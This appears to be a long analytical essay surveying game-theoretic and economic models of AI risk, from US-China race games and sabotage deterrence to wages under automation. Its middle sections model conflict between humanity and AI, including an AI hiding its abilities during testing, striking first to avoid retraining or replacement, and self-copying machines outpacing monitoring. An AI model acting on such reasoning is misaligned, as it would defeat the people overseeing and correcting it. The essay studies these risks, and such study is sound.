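This is the game of chicken, named after two drivers who speed towards each other to see who will swerve. Each country wants to accelerate if the other stays steady, and to stay steady if the other accelerates. In both stable outcomes, one country accelerates and the other stays steady. The danger is that both accelerate because each expects the other to give way.

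Inspectors would help more in some of the three games than in others. In the stag hunt, the United States should stay steady if it is more than two-thirds sure that China will too, so inspections that give it that much confidence would be enough.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, confidence alone doesn't help, just as a watchman who couldn't issue fines would not have helped Ada and Ben. But a real race takes time, and a country that sees its rival accelerate can accelerate too. If it catches up early enough, the cheat gets 5 instead of 7. When the chance of early detection is above one half, a country does worse on average by cheating than by cooperating.

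In a game of chicken, being able to see what a rival is doing can make things worse. A country that sees its rival has already committed to accelerating does best to give way, so each has a reason to commit first and make sure the other knows.

### How likely must disaster be?

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* makes the case for a stag hunt with an even simpler model. If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing happens and both get 0. If one side builds it, that side wins *W* with probability 1 − *q*, and with probability *q* it loses control and both sides suffer a doom worth *D*, a negative number. Building alone is worse than a joint pause when

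*q* > *W* / (*W* + |*D*|)

If doom is as bad as winning is good, restraint makes sense only when *q* is above 50%. If doom is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%. The essay is replying to the claim that the chance of doom would have to be "well north of 50%" for restraint to make sense. It points out that two heads of AI companies, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, have publicly put that chance at 10% or more.

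The formula doesn't include how bad it is to lose the race, so fear of losing cannot by itself turn this stag hunt into a Prisoner's Dilemma. But that fear does raise the amount of trust a pause needs. Let *W* be 1, *D* be −9 and *q* be 20%, and give each side an equal chance of winning if both race. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a side should pause when it is at least 44% sure that the other will. If losing is five times as bad as winning is good, it needs to be 71% sure. Aschenbrenner's worry about being left behind is therefore still a reason to expect a race, though the two sides would race because they mistrust each other, not because they prefer racing. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) likewise calls the contest a trust dilemma, and argues that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, racing for it would also raise the risk of a great-power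 war.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a disaster must be for a moratorium to serve each state's interests. In their model, a state that races has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI if it wins, while a state that pauses builds more slowly and with complete safety. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest where small leads matter a great deal, their formulas give the following results. The left column compares the harm of a disaster with the benefit of winning safely.

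| Harm of a disaster | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| Less than 1.6 times the benefit | Both race |
| Between 1.6 and 8.9 times | Both pause, or both race |
| More than 8.9 times | Both pause |

If the runner-up keeps 30% of the winner's benefit, the thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9. If the outcome is less predictable (twice the "technological uncertainty" in the model), they fall to 0.8 and 2.2.

The outcome can be different when one state is stronger. Suppose the stronger state would win nine times in ten if both paused, and a disaster is twice as bad as winning is good. The stronger state then does best to pause whatever its rival does, but the weaker one races because it has little chance of winning if it is careful.

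At the same 15% risk, a joint pause is stable under the online essay's formula only if a disaster is at least 5.7 times as bad as winning is good, compared with 1.6 times in the model of Roussel and colleagues. One reason is that nobody gets anything from a pause in the essay, whereas in the model a state that pauses still has an even chance of a safe victory if its rival pauses too. What a joint pause yields is a critical assumption in Rodrik's sense, so anyone proposing a moratorium should say whether it would end.

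Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments are coming to see loss of control as more harmful, citing open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that several countries have set up. This evidence is suggestive, but a government can fund a safety institute and still think losing the race would be worse than losing control.

### Races that unfold over time

A race lasts years, so each side can respond to what the other does. In a second model by Abraham and colleagues, AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does both countries earn returns from their existing AI. Suppose each country in the Prisoner's Dilemma above commits to one pace until AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, both staying steady is stable as long as each country would earn at least 0.11 more per round by staying steady than by accelerating alone, perhaps because customers pay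 more for reliable products. If the chance is 50%, the difference has to be at least 1, so restraint becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer.

In a 2026 model for RAND, Root is more pessimistic about the effect of time. The model starts from the one-shot game in which the United States and China sabotage each other, then adds AGI "wonder weapons", repeated play and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, each of which makes the rivalry worse. Repeated play gives countries more chances to punish cheating, but it only helps if they expect the game to go on long enough for punishment to matter. Conditions for cooperation, in the form of an effort to stop the technology spreading, appear only when Root includes risks that build up and threaten both countries, such as misuse or AI systems with the wrong goals.

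Companies may face similar choices. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up, and the heads of several rival companies supported the idea. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down voluntarily. In their model, each firm can develop AI at any speed up to a maximum and can change speed at any time, while safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

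If the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium and a lasting joint slowdown is not. If the risk is high, the pacing strategy is an equilibrium and racing is not. At risk levels in between, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, but racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety improves almost as fast as the firms can develop their systems. Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide its best systems for longer can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. The model assumes that firms don't care about harm to anyone else, and pacing would be easier if they did.

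*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, looks at two firms that cannot restart once they stop. If each firm immediately detects when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If detection is slow enough, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. But when a firm is only moderately confident that its rival is rational, faster detection can instead tempt it to wait for the rival to stop first.

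*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides a little evidence on how people behave in such games. Participants' unsafe choices depended on their position in the race and on what their rivals had done. Their general willingness to take risks, measured separately, did not significantly predict those choices. These analyses were exploratory, and people playing a laboratory game have much less to lose than a government. If the result holds up, choosing cautious people to run AI projects would help less than one might hope, because a cautious person who falls behind may also start making unsafe choices.

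### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

So far, each side has responded to a rival's racing mainly by racing too, but it could also attack the rival's project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that this possibility already deters states from trying to dominate the world through AI. It calls the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. On this account, a state doesn't make an aggressive bid for dominance because it knows its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start by tampering with a training run, go on to cyberattacks on power and cooling, and finally bomb the datacentres.

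The claim that states can sabotage each other's AI projects is about technology, while the claims that a rival would actually attack and that no state will bid for dominance are equilibrium claims. In Root's model the two countries routinely sabotage each other, whereas under MAIM the threat of sabotage works so well that they seldom need to carry it out. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), according to which a regime of this kind may also be the default, allows for both possibilities. Countries could escalate through increasingly serious attacks, or they could restrain themselves to avoid provoking one.

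MAIM relies on at least three assumptions about technology. The first is that rivals can see the project. Large datacentres are hard to hide, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect spies and hackers to find out what goes on inside them. This is convincing for a project that needs an enormous new building, but less so for a breakthrough in training methods that a company can use on machines it already owns.

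The warning also has to come in time. If the last step from a strong AI system to a dominant one took weeks, a rival might learn of it too late. The rival could strike earlier, while the datacentre is still under construction, but at that stage a bid for dominance may look just like an ordinary commercial project. A state that attacked every large datacentre would start conflicts over business investments.

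The sabotage also has to work. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by one of three RAND researchers who had earlier criticised MAIM, argues that the threat isn't credible because neither country can carry it out without using nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds that covert sabotage may become infeasible, and that deterrence would be unstable if only the threat of missiles remained. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the most obvious defence, putting datacentres deep underground, would take years longer, cost far more, and still leave the project exposed to hackers, disloyal staff and attack during construction. This is a good answer about bombs, but it doesn't show that hacking would stop a well-guarded project for long. Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme by less than three months.

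Deterrence can fail even if each of these conditions probably holds. Suppose a successful bid is worth 10 to a state, a sabotaged bid is worth −2, and not bidding is worth 0. The state will hold back only if the chance of sabotage is above 83%. If there is a 90% chance that the rival sees the project in time, a 90% chance that it then decides to attack, and a 90% chance that the attack works, the chance of sabotage is only 73%, so the state makes the bid.

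No study of technology can settle whether the rival will attack. Suppose losing the race would do the rival 10 units of harm, a war would do it 50, and sabotage works nine times in ten. Attacking then makes sense only if the chance that it starts a war is below 18%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also raise the risk of escalation as an objection. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that a state would fear for its survival if another state built superintelligence, whether or not that other state kept control of it. In the example, this would make the harm from losing far greater than 10. To make a war less likely, they also propose that states agree in advance on which acts of sabotage count as minor, build datacentres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks a harmless project by mistake.

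These proposals would make MAIM more stable, but they also give reason to doubt that it is already in force. If states still have to agree on what counts as minor sabotage, a government planning a bid today cannot be sure what would provoke an attack. A period without sabotage wouldn't show whether MAIM was in force. The threat might have worked, but it is also possible that nobody had yet made a serious bid, or that rivals hadn't noticed one.

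## If AI systems become far more capable than people, must people lose control?

Many people fear a conflict between humanity and AI systems more than a war between states. They usually argue that AI systems will take over because they will be far more capable than we are. Greater capability would help AI systems win a fight, but it doesn't explain why a fight would start, since a side that is sure to win can often get most of what it wants by asking.

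### Why the stronger side might prefer a deal

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the puzzle that wars keep happening even though they destroy lives and property on both sides. If both sides know this, they would do better to agree on roughly the division that a war would produce and keep what the war would destroy. An explanation of war therefore has to show what stopped the two sides from finding a deal that both preferred, not just that one side expected to gain by fighting.

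Suppose an AI system and humanity are in dispute over resources worth 100. The AI has a 90% chance of winning a war, the winner takes everything, and fighting costs each side 5. On average, war gives the AI 90 − 5, or 85, and gives people 10 − 5, or 5. Both sides therefore prefer any deal in which the AI gets between 85 and 95 and people get the rest. In general, the stronger side's share in such a deal lies between

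its chance of winning − its own cost of fighting

and

its chance of winning + the other side's cost of fighting

with everything measured as a share of the prize. A bigger military advantage moves this range but doesn't close it. Even an AI that was certain to win would rather leave people 4 than pay 5 to fight them.

Fearon's result depends on three further assumptions: that there is one true probability of victory, that neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake, and that the sides can divide the prize however they like. It also assumes that war causes losses. In the apples-and-loaves model, the AI could kill everyone without any loss to itself, so no deal could be better for it than an attack.

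A deal can be better for people than war and still be terrible for them. In the example, people get between 5% and 15% of the world's resources. Even if they got 15%, the AI would have the other 85% and would make most of the important decisions. The most people can get is a share equal to their chance of winning plus the AI's cost of fighting. Suppose the AI were certain to win. If a war would cost it only 1% of the world's resources, people could keep at most 1%. If it depended on power stations that only people could run, so that a war would cost it 30%, they could keep up to 30%. So Fearon's argument gives some reason to doubt that a superior AI would exterminate people, but much less reason to think people would stay in charge.

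### What could prevent a deal with an AI

Fearon finds two convincing explanations for why rational leaders fail to reach a deal, and a third that is possible but weaker.

One is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has a reason to exaggerate or hide them. In the example, no deal is possible if the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 110%. An AI that hid its abilities during testing could cause this by leading people to overestimate their chances. If it later told people how strong it was, they might not believe the claim, because a weak system would have reason to say the same. But engineers can copy an AI and test the copy in thousands of simulated situations, which a general can't do with an enemy army. Gartzke's reply to Fearon, *War Is in the Error Term*, adds that Fearon's conditions are necessary for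 war but not sufficient, so which disputes end in war is partly a matter of chance.

The weaker explanation is that some prizes cannot be divided. Switching off an AI or changing its goals may look like an all-or-nothing decision. Fearon doubts that many disputes are all-or-nothing, because the sides can usually compensate each other, link one issue to another or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. A company could similarly offer an AI some computing time now, or store a copy and promise to run it later, though the AI would have to believe the promise.

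The remaining explanation is the inability to commit, the one AI seems most likely to make worse. Suppose the winner of a war between people and an AI gets 100, and each side loses 5 by fighting. People would have a 90% chance of winning today, but in ten years the AI would have a 90% chance. A war today would give people 85 on average. If they wait, they can expect at most 15, because by then the AI could get 85 by fighting.

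The AI would promise today to let people keep 90 forever, since a war now would bring it only 5. But in ten years it would have a strong reason to break the promise, and no court would be strong enough to stop it. So people attack now, although both sides would prefer a promise that the AI could not break. Fearon stresses that war results from the rising side's inability to commit to how it will act later, not from the shift in power alone.

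The speed of the shift matters. If people's chance of winning were going to fall only from 90% to 85%, a deal that gave them 87 would be better than war for both sides, both today and after the shift. For a single shift, a lasting deal exists as long as the drop is smaller than the total the two sides would lose by fighting, which is 10 here. Rising countries usually take decades to overtake their rivals. An AI system might do it in months, by copying itself or helping to train a better version.

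The AI could face the same problem. If it expects its developers to retrain or replace it soon, it may decide to act while it still can. A large advantage from striking first also rules out a deal. If whoever attacks first wins 60% of the time, each side expects 55 from attacking first, and no division of 100 gives both that much.

Better technology could also make commitment easier. If engineers could read an AI's goals reliably, they could check whether it intended to keep a promise, and perhaps whether it would still intend to after becoming stronger. People have never been able to do this with a foreign government. Anyone who argues that conflict is likely should therefore say how quickly power will shift and how well each side can check the other's intentions.

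### Giving AI systems something to lose

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) ask whether the law could make peace between people and AI systems more attractive. They consider AI systems that can plan strategically, have goals somewhat different from ours and are "moderately powerful", meaning people can't reliably control them and they can't reliably defeat people. Each side can either attack the other or ignore it. People attack by shutting down the AI, retraining it or taking total control of it, while the AI attacks by permanently preventing people from getting in its way.

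| | AIs attack | AIs ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so mutual attack is the only equilibrium. That result depends only on how each side ranks the outcomes. Salib and Goldstein assume that a successful attacker gains the resources the other side would have used, fighting destroys some of what both want, attacking is better than having to defend, and two attacks destroy more than one.

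They argue that current law helps create this situation. An AI belongs to the company that built it, and a company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would rather have one that shares 80%. If the AI resisted replacement, the police and perhaps the army would take the company's side. So the AI expects people to shut it down however it behaves, and threatening to punish it for bad behaviour adds almost no deterrent. The company also takes too little care, because it gets the benefit of replacing the AI while everyone shares the risk of retaliation.

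Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies already can. They think a right not to be switched off would often fail, because whatever an AI gained from it, people would lose, and people can't credibly promise to respect it as AI systems grow stronger. A contract not to destroy humanity would be useless, since nobody would be left to enforce it, but courts could enforce billions of small contracts. For example, people might give an AI computing power in return for a cure for a cancer. Both sides would benefit from each deal and would lose those benefits in a war.

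Suppose trade eventually adds 6,000 to what each side gets from peace. Peace is then worth 9,000 to each, compared with 5,000 for a surprise attack, so mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium. Mutual attack is still an equilibrium, because a side that expects to be attacked gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by holding back. The Prisoner's Dilemma has become a stag hunt, and each side does better to keep the peace if it is more than 20% sure that the other will. If trade added only 3,000, each would need to be more than 50% sure. If it added less than 2,000, the game would still be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

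The proposal therefore depends on whether people will have anything to sell that AI systems want, which is closely related to what happens to human wages. Another problem, which the simple table leaves out, is that an AI that can own property can buy more computers and become more powerful. If this raised the value of a surprise attack from 5,000 to 10,000, the AI would gain more by attacking than by keeping the peace, which is worth 9,000. Contract rights could then cause the shift in power that makes promises unreliable. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that these rights are "not a panacea" and discuss adding legal duties for AI systems.

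Another weakness is that the model treats all people as one player and all AI systems as another. Salib and Goldstein reply that the first AI of this kind might exist as millions of copies with identical goals, and that its success might discourage investment in competitors. This is a fair defence of treating the AI systems as one player, but it is less convincing for people, since they also argue that a company can start a conflict whose harm falls on everyone else. For example, one company might start a war by trying to retrain its AI by force, even if most people wanted peace.

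A war against people could become less likely if there were several AI systems. If ten systems with different goals had to share winnings of 5,000, each would get only 500 and would have to trust the other nine. Any of them might do better by warning people for a reward.

Salib and Goldstein also accept that the right starting point might be a stag hunt or a game of chicken, and say they chose the Prisoner's Dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. If an AI still needed people to repair its hardware, its payoff from a surprise attack might be only 2,500. If people depended equally on the AI, peace would be an equilibrium without any new rights.

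### Losing control without a fight

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors, describes how people could lose control even if no AI attacked them or planned to. The paper argues that institutions serve us reasonably well partly because they need us. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on. If AI systems could fill these roles better and more cheaply, institutions would have less reason to serve people's interests.

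Competition could push everyone toward giving up control. Suppose keeping people in charge of important decisions adds 5% to a company's costs, in an industry where profits are only 4% of costs. A company that insists on human managers will go bankrupt, even if its owners, workers and customers would all prefer an economy run by people. A government that gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages cannot ignore a general strike, but it can if it later gets 95% of its revenue from taxes on AI companies.

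These changes may also reinforce one another. Companies that no longer need workers can spend profits lobbying for weaker regulation, and AI-generated media can influence what voters ask for. By the time people want to reverse these changes, they may have lost the economic and political power to do it.

The main technological question in this argument is how completely AI can replace people, including in the jobs that give them bargaining power. The argument also assumes that companies and governments serve people mainly because they need them, which is a claim about institutions and motives.

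*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores a similar possibility as an unlikely but catastrophic outcome. Throughout history, the rich have depended on other people to work and fight for them. If AI and robots ended this dependence, the rich would have reason to undo reforms such as public education and no reason to support a universal basic income. People would still control the AI, but only a few of them would, and for everyone else that might not be much better than losing control to the machines.

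### Machines that make too many copies of themselves

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) shows how people could lose out in a competitive market even though they own all the firms and can unplug any machine. In the model, each machine uses electricity to produce output. Its software determines how much of the output becomes new machines, which run the same software, and how much becomes goods for people. The software is programmed to make *h* new machines first and then use any remaining capacity for goods. Machines have to be replaced every period, so the best value of *h* is 1.

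Occasionally a copying error creates a machine with a slightly higher *h*. What happens next depends on what buyers can see.

If buyers can read the machines' software perfectly, the greedy machines sell for nothing, so firms have no reason to give them enough electricity to multiply. Ely and Szentes prove that these prices can keep the efficient outcome stable. If buyers can't tell the machines apart at all, they give every machine the same amount of electricity, and the greedy ones spread. In the only stable outcome, machines then produce only more machines and people consume nothing.

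One might expect an intermediate result when buyers can see almost everything. But Ely and Szentes find that the outcome is as bad as when they see nothing. In this version, buyers see a noisy reading of how many copies a machine made. If the error is never more than *a*, they can be sure that something is wrong only when the reading is above 1 + *a*. Even if they scrap every machine that gives itself away, the number of greedy machines grows each generation by a factor of at least

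*h* × (chance that the reading is no higher than 1 + *a*)

Suppose the error is at most 0.1, and its likelihood falls in a straight line from a peak at zero to nothing at 0.1. A machine that makes 5% too many copies is caught 12.5% of the time, so its kind shrinks by about 8% per generation. A machine that makes 1% too many is caught only 0.5% of the time, so its kind grows by about 0.5% per generation. More accurate readings don't remove the problem, because some smaller deviation always spreads faster than buyers can catch it.

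The outcome depends on how well buyers can tell what the software will do. That is the only difference between the three versions, and the machines are equally productive in all of them.

The theorem describes where the economy ends up, but not how long it takes to get there. In the example, the fastest-spreading type needs about 1,400 generations to become a thousand times as common. If the readings were ten times as accurate, it would need about 138,000. Better monitoring could therefore delay the outcome considerably, though the length of the delay would depend on how quickly machines replace themselves.

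The proof assumes that errors become vanishingly rare as they approach the maximum size, and this assumption is also critical in Rodrik's sense. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, a machine that made 1% too many copies would be detected 5% of the time, and its kind could die out.

Ely and Szentes also leave out government. Suppose a regulator could read software perfectly, inspected one machine in a hundred each generation, and scrapped any that were greedy. In the first example, this would stop every greedy type, because none grows by more than 0.5% per generation and the inspections would remove 1%. Perfect reading may be impossible, but a regulator could study a few machines far more closely than an ordinary buyer would study each one.

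### Can markets and democracy hold?

In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), Goldstein and Salib argue that forecasts of gradual disempowerment pay too little attention to how societies respond. They compare these forecasts to Karl Marx's. Marx identified real pressures towards low wages and concentrated wealth but failed to "solve for the equilibrium": industrial growth eventually raised wages, and voters created the welfare state. Goldstein and Salib expect markets and democratic government to adapt to AI too, though perhaps only after radical reforms.

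One reply to *Gradual Disempowerment* is that if AI replaces most workers, most voters will want redistribution to avoid starving, and elected leaders will have to provide it to stay in office. People will then have money to spend, so businesses will continue to make what people want.

This is a good reply to the fear of mass poverty but a weaker one to the fear of losing control. Suppose the law lets AI systems own property, and people and AI systems each start with half of all wealth. If people's wealth grows by 5% a year and the AI systems' wealth by 10%, after 50 years people will be over 11 times as rich but will own only 9% of the total. As long as voters still have the power to do so, they could keep the shares equal by transferring 2.5% of the AI systems' wealth to people each year.

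*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a government funded by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens. Goldstein and Salib reply that this misapplies the economist Hazem Beblawi's theory of oil states, which is about governments that live on income from abroad and need only a few citizens to collect it. A government that taxed AI at home would still depend on the AI's owners, who could refuse to pay or stop production. If a single company owned all the AI, voters could easily tax it heavily or take it over.

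These two replies work in different circumstances. The threat to stop production gives ordinary people power only if many of them own AI. If one company owns it all, the public has to rely on a government strong enough to overrule that company. That may be difficult if the company also supplies the software for the police and the army. Goldstein and Salib rightly complain that *Gradual Disempowerment* says little about who will own AI. They add that tax policy can affect who owns it, since people who receive a share of the profits can buy a share of the machines.

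They also use a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson in which democracy solves a commitment problem much like Fearon's. When the poor are close to revolt, the rich want to promise them a share of the wealth, but the poor don't believe the promise because the rich could take the money back once the danger had passed. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise credible, since taking it back would require a coup or broad consent.

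But the vote protects people only as long as coups are difficult. Suppose a country's rulers can keep 40% of its wealth under democracy, 95% after a successful coup and nothing after a failed one. A coup is worth attempting if its chance of success is above 42%. If soldiers would probably refuse to fire on their fellow citizens, the chance might be only 10%. An army of obedient machines might raise it to 60%, and the vote would no longer protect anyone.

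Goldstein and Salib respond that new technology may also give citizens more dangerous weapons, and that AI systems may have goals of their own that bring them into conflict with rulers. I doubt either would be much comfort. If citizens could all threaten catastrophe, they would be living in Bostrom's vulnerable world, and AI systems that disobeyed a dictator might disobey everyone else too. Goldstein and Salib also observe that no institution has ever dominated the world so completely that it could lock in its values forever. That is true, but every earlier government needed people to enforce its orders.

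Elections would also need new rules. If every AI system had a vote, anyone could win by buying enough computers to run millions of loyal voters. Goldstein and Salib suggest excluding systems that merely follow a person's wishes and limiting the total share of votes that other AI systems can have. They think these rules should probably be in the constitution, so that an ordinary majority couldn't remove them.

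Even a healthy democracy might struggle to compete with a state that spent nothing on its citizens and everything on machines. *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* reports a disagreement about this. Morgan MacInnes, presenting work with Allan Dafoe, argued that competition sometimes forces states to treat their own people badly. Liam Patell replied that if there are only two states, there is an equilibrium in which citizens' welfare survives. The organisers had not yet seen an especially plausible path on which human interests remain protected.

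The most encouraging real-world example that Goldstein and Salib offer is Norway, whose government has remained responsive to its people despite great oil wealth. However, Norway was already a democracy when it found the oil, and it still needs its people to work and to defend the country. Its experience suggests that good institutions can survive a later influx of wealth. It is weaker evidence on whether people could build such institutions once their government no longer needed them, which is a reason to settle who owns and taxes AI while governments still need their people.

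## If machines can do all human work, must wages fall?

People's bargaining power, with AI systems or with governments that use them, depends partly on whether anyone will still pay for human work. Even if machines can do every job, wages also depend on how many machines there are, what it costs to run one more, and what buyers want. The common assumption that nobody will then pay for human work therefore doesn't follow from what the technology can do alone.

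### Comparative advantage and the price of a copy

Someone who is worse than everyone else at everything can still find well-paid work because of *comparative advantage*. A producer has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less than others do by performing it. Smith (2024) applies the idea to machines in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. In one example, a unit of computing power can produce $1,000 of value as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200 in a one-hour appointment. If there is only one unit, it should do the engineering and the human should see the patient. Switching it to medicine would add $800 of medical care but lose $2,000 of engineering.

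The example works only if there is just one unit of the AI. If the hospital could rent a second for $20, the AI could do both jobs, and few patients would pay the human doctor's old fee. So the argument must include another primitive, the cost of running another copy.

Suppose a person writes 10 reports a day and a copy of an AI system writes 1,000 that are just as good. If a copy rents for $20 a day, competition pushes the price of a report down to 2 cents, and the person earns 20 cents a day. If computing power is so scarce that a copy rents for $100,000 a day, a report sells for $100 and the person earns $1,000. Productivity is the same in both cases, and the wage is always one hundredth of the rent because the person writes one hundredth as many reports as the copy.

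The person may earn more in another job. If they can teach a tenth as many pupils as a copy can, they could earn up to a tenth of the rent, which is $2 a day in the first case and $10,000 in the second. The person's comparative advantage is in teaching, but comparative advantage doesn't determine the rent. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* similarly objects that although some human work will keep its value, this implies nothing about wages or the number of jobs.

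Supply and demand set the rent. Firms bid for copies according to what they can earn from them, and chip makers build more chips as long as the rent covers the cost. Smith argues that AI will never become too cheap for comparative advantage to matter, because a richer society will keep finding more valuable uses for it. That is a forecast that demand will keep up with supply, and the record is mixed. In a June 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the economist Philip Trammell said that under Moore's law, the long fall in the cost of computing, the value of computation halves every 18 months. Patel pointed out that an H100, a widely used AI chip, nevertheless cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, because smarter models had made each chip more useful. Three years is too short to show where the price will settle once chip makers have had time to build more factories.

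*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) generalises the result about reports. In its model, computers can do all economically valuable work, and wages approach the value of the computing power needed to reproduce what a person does. People may still do some work because the computers are needed for more important work. Wages don't fall to zero, but labour's share of income does, because computing power keeps growing while the number of people doesn't.

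Earning 20 cents a day would also matter less if everything else became as cheap as reports, since 20 cents would still buy ten of them. But the person couldn't afford to eat if a day's food cost $10. Growing food takes land and energy, which datacentres also need, so AI could keep food expensive while making reports almost free. Smith compares this with the case of horses. They could still pull carts after motor vehicles arrived, but the city land and human care they needed had become more valuable for other uses.

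When he reposted the essay in 2026, Smith stressed that the optimistic case needs some limit on AI that doesn't apply to people. That limit could be technological, such as a shortage of chips, or institutional, such as a law restricting how much land and energy datacentres can use. A government could introduce such a law even if chips became plentiful.

### How easily machines replace people

The example so far has assumed that machines and people produce identical reports. Usually they are less interchangeable. Economists measure how interchangeable two inputs are with the *elasticity of substitution*, written *σ* (sigma). If machines become 1% cheaper relative to workers, firms increase their use of machines relative to workers by *σ*%. The elasticity is zero for inputs that only work together, like left and right shoes, and infinite for perfect substitutes.

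A production function gives the output *Y* that an economy gets from *K* machines and *L* workers. A common one is

*Y* = (½*K*^*ρ* + ½*L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = 1 − 1/*σ*

When *σ* is 1, this becomes the square root of *K* × *L*. In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output, which gives

wage = ½ × (*Y*/*L*)^(1/*σ*)

Multiplying the wage by *L* and dividing by *Y* gives labour's share of income:

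labour's share = ½ × (*Y*/*L*)^(1/*σ* − 1)

Adding machines raises output per worker, *Y*/*L*. The power in the wage formula is positive for every finite *σ*, so wages rise. If *σ* is infinite, the power is zero and wages stay the same. Labour's share rises when *σ* is below 1, because the power in its formula is then positive. It stays constant when *σ* is 1, where the power is zero, and falls when *σ* is above 1, where the power is negative.

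The table starts with one machine per worker, when labour gets half of all income, and then adds machines.

| Elasticity | Wages with 100 machines per worker | Labour's share | Wages with 10,000 machines per worker | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.9 times as high | 99% | 4 times as high | 99.99% |
| 1 | 10 times | 50% | 100 times | 50% |
| 2 | 5.5 times | 9% | 50.5 times | 1% |
| Infinite | Unchanged | 1% | Unchanged | 0.01% |

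If the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers is 0.5, there soon aren't enough workers to use the machines, so wages can never rise more than fourfold unless technology also makes workers more productive. If the elasticity is 2, labour's share of income falls to 1% while wages rise fiftyfold. So even if labour's share will collapse, it doesn't follow that wages will.

Wages can still fall if AI raises the elasticity of substitution itself. Suppose this economy had 100 machines per worker and an elasticity of 1, so that wages were ten times their starting level. If AI then made machines perfect substitutes for people, wages would drop by 90%, back to their starting level, although total output would rise.

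Trammell and Korinek survey many such cases and add other inputs. They point out that perfect substitutes for workers could exist long before they affect anyone's pay, because no firm will use a robot that costs more to rent than a person costs to employ. In one group of models, wages rise while robots are too expensive and stop rising once robots become cheap enough to compete, so an apparent breakthrough in what machines can do may be only a fall in their price.

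A fixed supply of land makes the outlook for wages worse. Suppose output is the square root of the product of land and workers, and robots count as workers. If robots make the workforce 100 times as large, output and landowners' income rise tenfold, but each worker, human or robot, earns a tenth as much as before. If other inputs are poor substitutes for land, landowners eventually receive nearly all income and wages fall towards zero.

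Wages also depend on who builds the robots. Trammell and Korinek describe a model by Dilip Mookherjee and Debraj Ray in which robots can replace people in making ordinary goods. If making robots still requires people, human work continues to limit the whole economy and labour's share of income stays high. Once robots are good enough at making more robots, labour's share falls to zero and wages settle at a lower level. Two forecasters who agree that robots will do every job in shops and hospitals could therefore still disagree about wages, because they disagree about whether making robots will require people.

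### From replaced workers to extreme inequality

Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, go on to ask who will own the machines. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that, without strong redistribution, inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think this was wrong about the past. When the elasticity is below 1, extra capital raises wages and cuts returns so much that owners' share of income falls. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates, which found strong evidence that machines have not been good substitutes for workers in the United States. But they think Piketty will be right about the future, because AI will raise the elasticity above 1.

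Their argument needs several assumptions, which support different parts of the conclusion.

| Assumption | Kind | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Machines are abundant, and everything people buy has a machine-made version that they accept as a close substitute | Mixed: technology and tastes | Nearly all income goes to owners of capital |
| Some people keep saving a larger share of their income than others | Behavioural | The gap between owners keeps growing |
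| Large investors earn higher returns, partly because fast-growing firms stay private | Mostly institutional | Those who start out richest pull further ahead |
| Property stays secure, and heirs can't or don't squander it | Institutional and behavioural | Fortunes last for generations |
| Machines can work anywhere, without skilled local workers | Technological | Poor countries stop catching up, and capital can easily move to avoid taxes |
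| Countries compete to attract capital | Equilibrium claim | Taxing capital requires international agreement |

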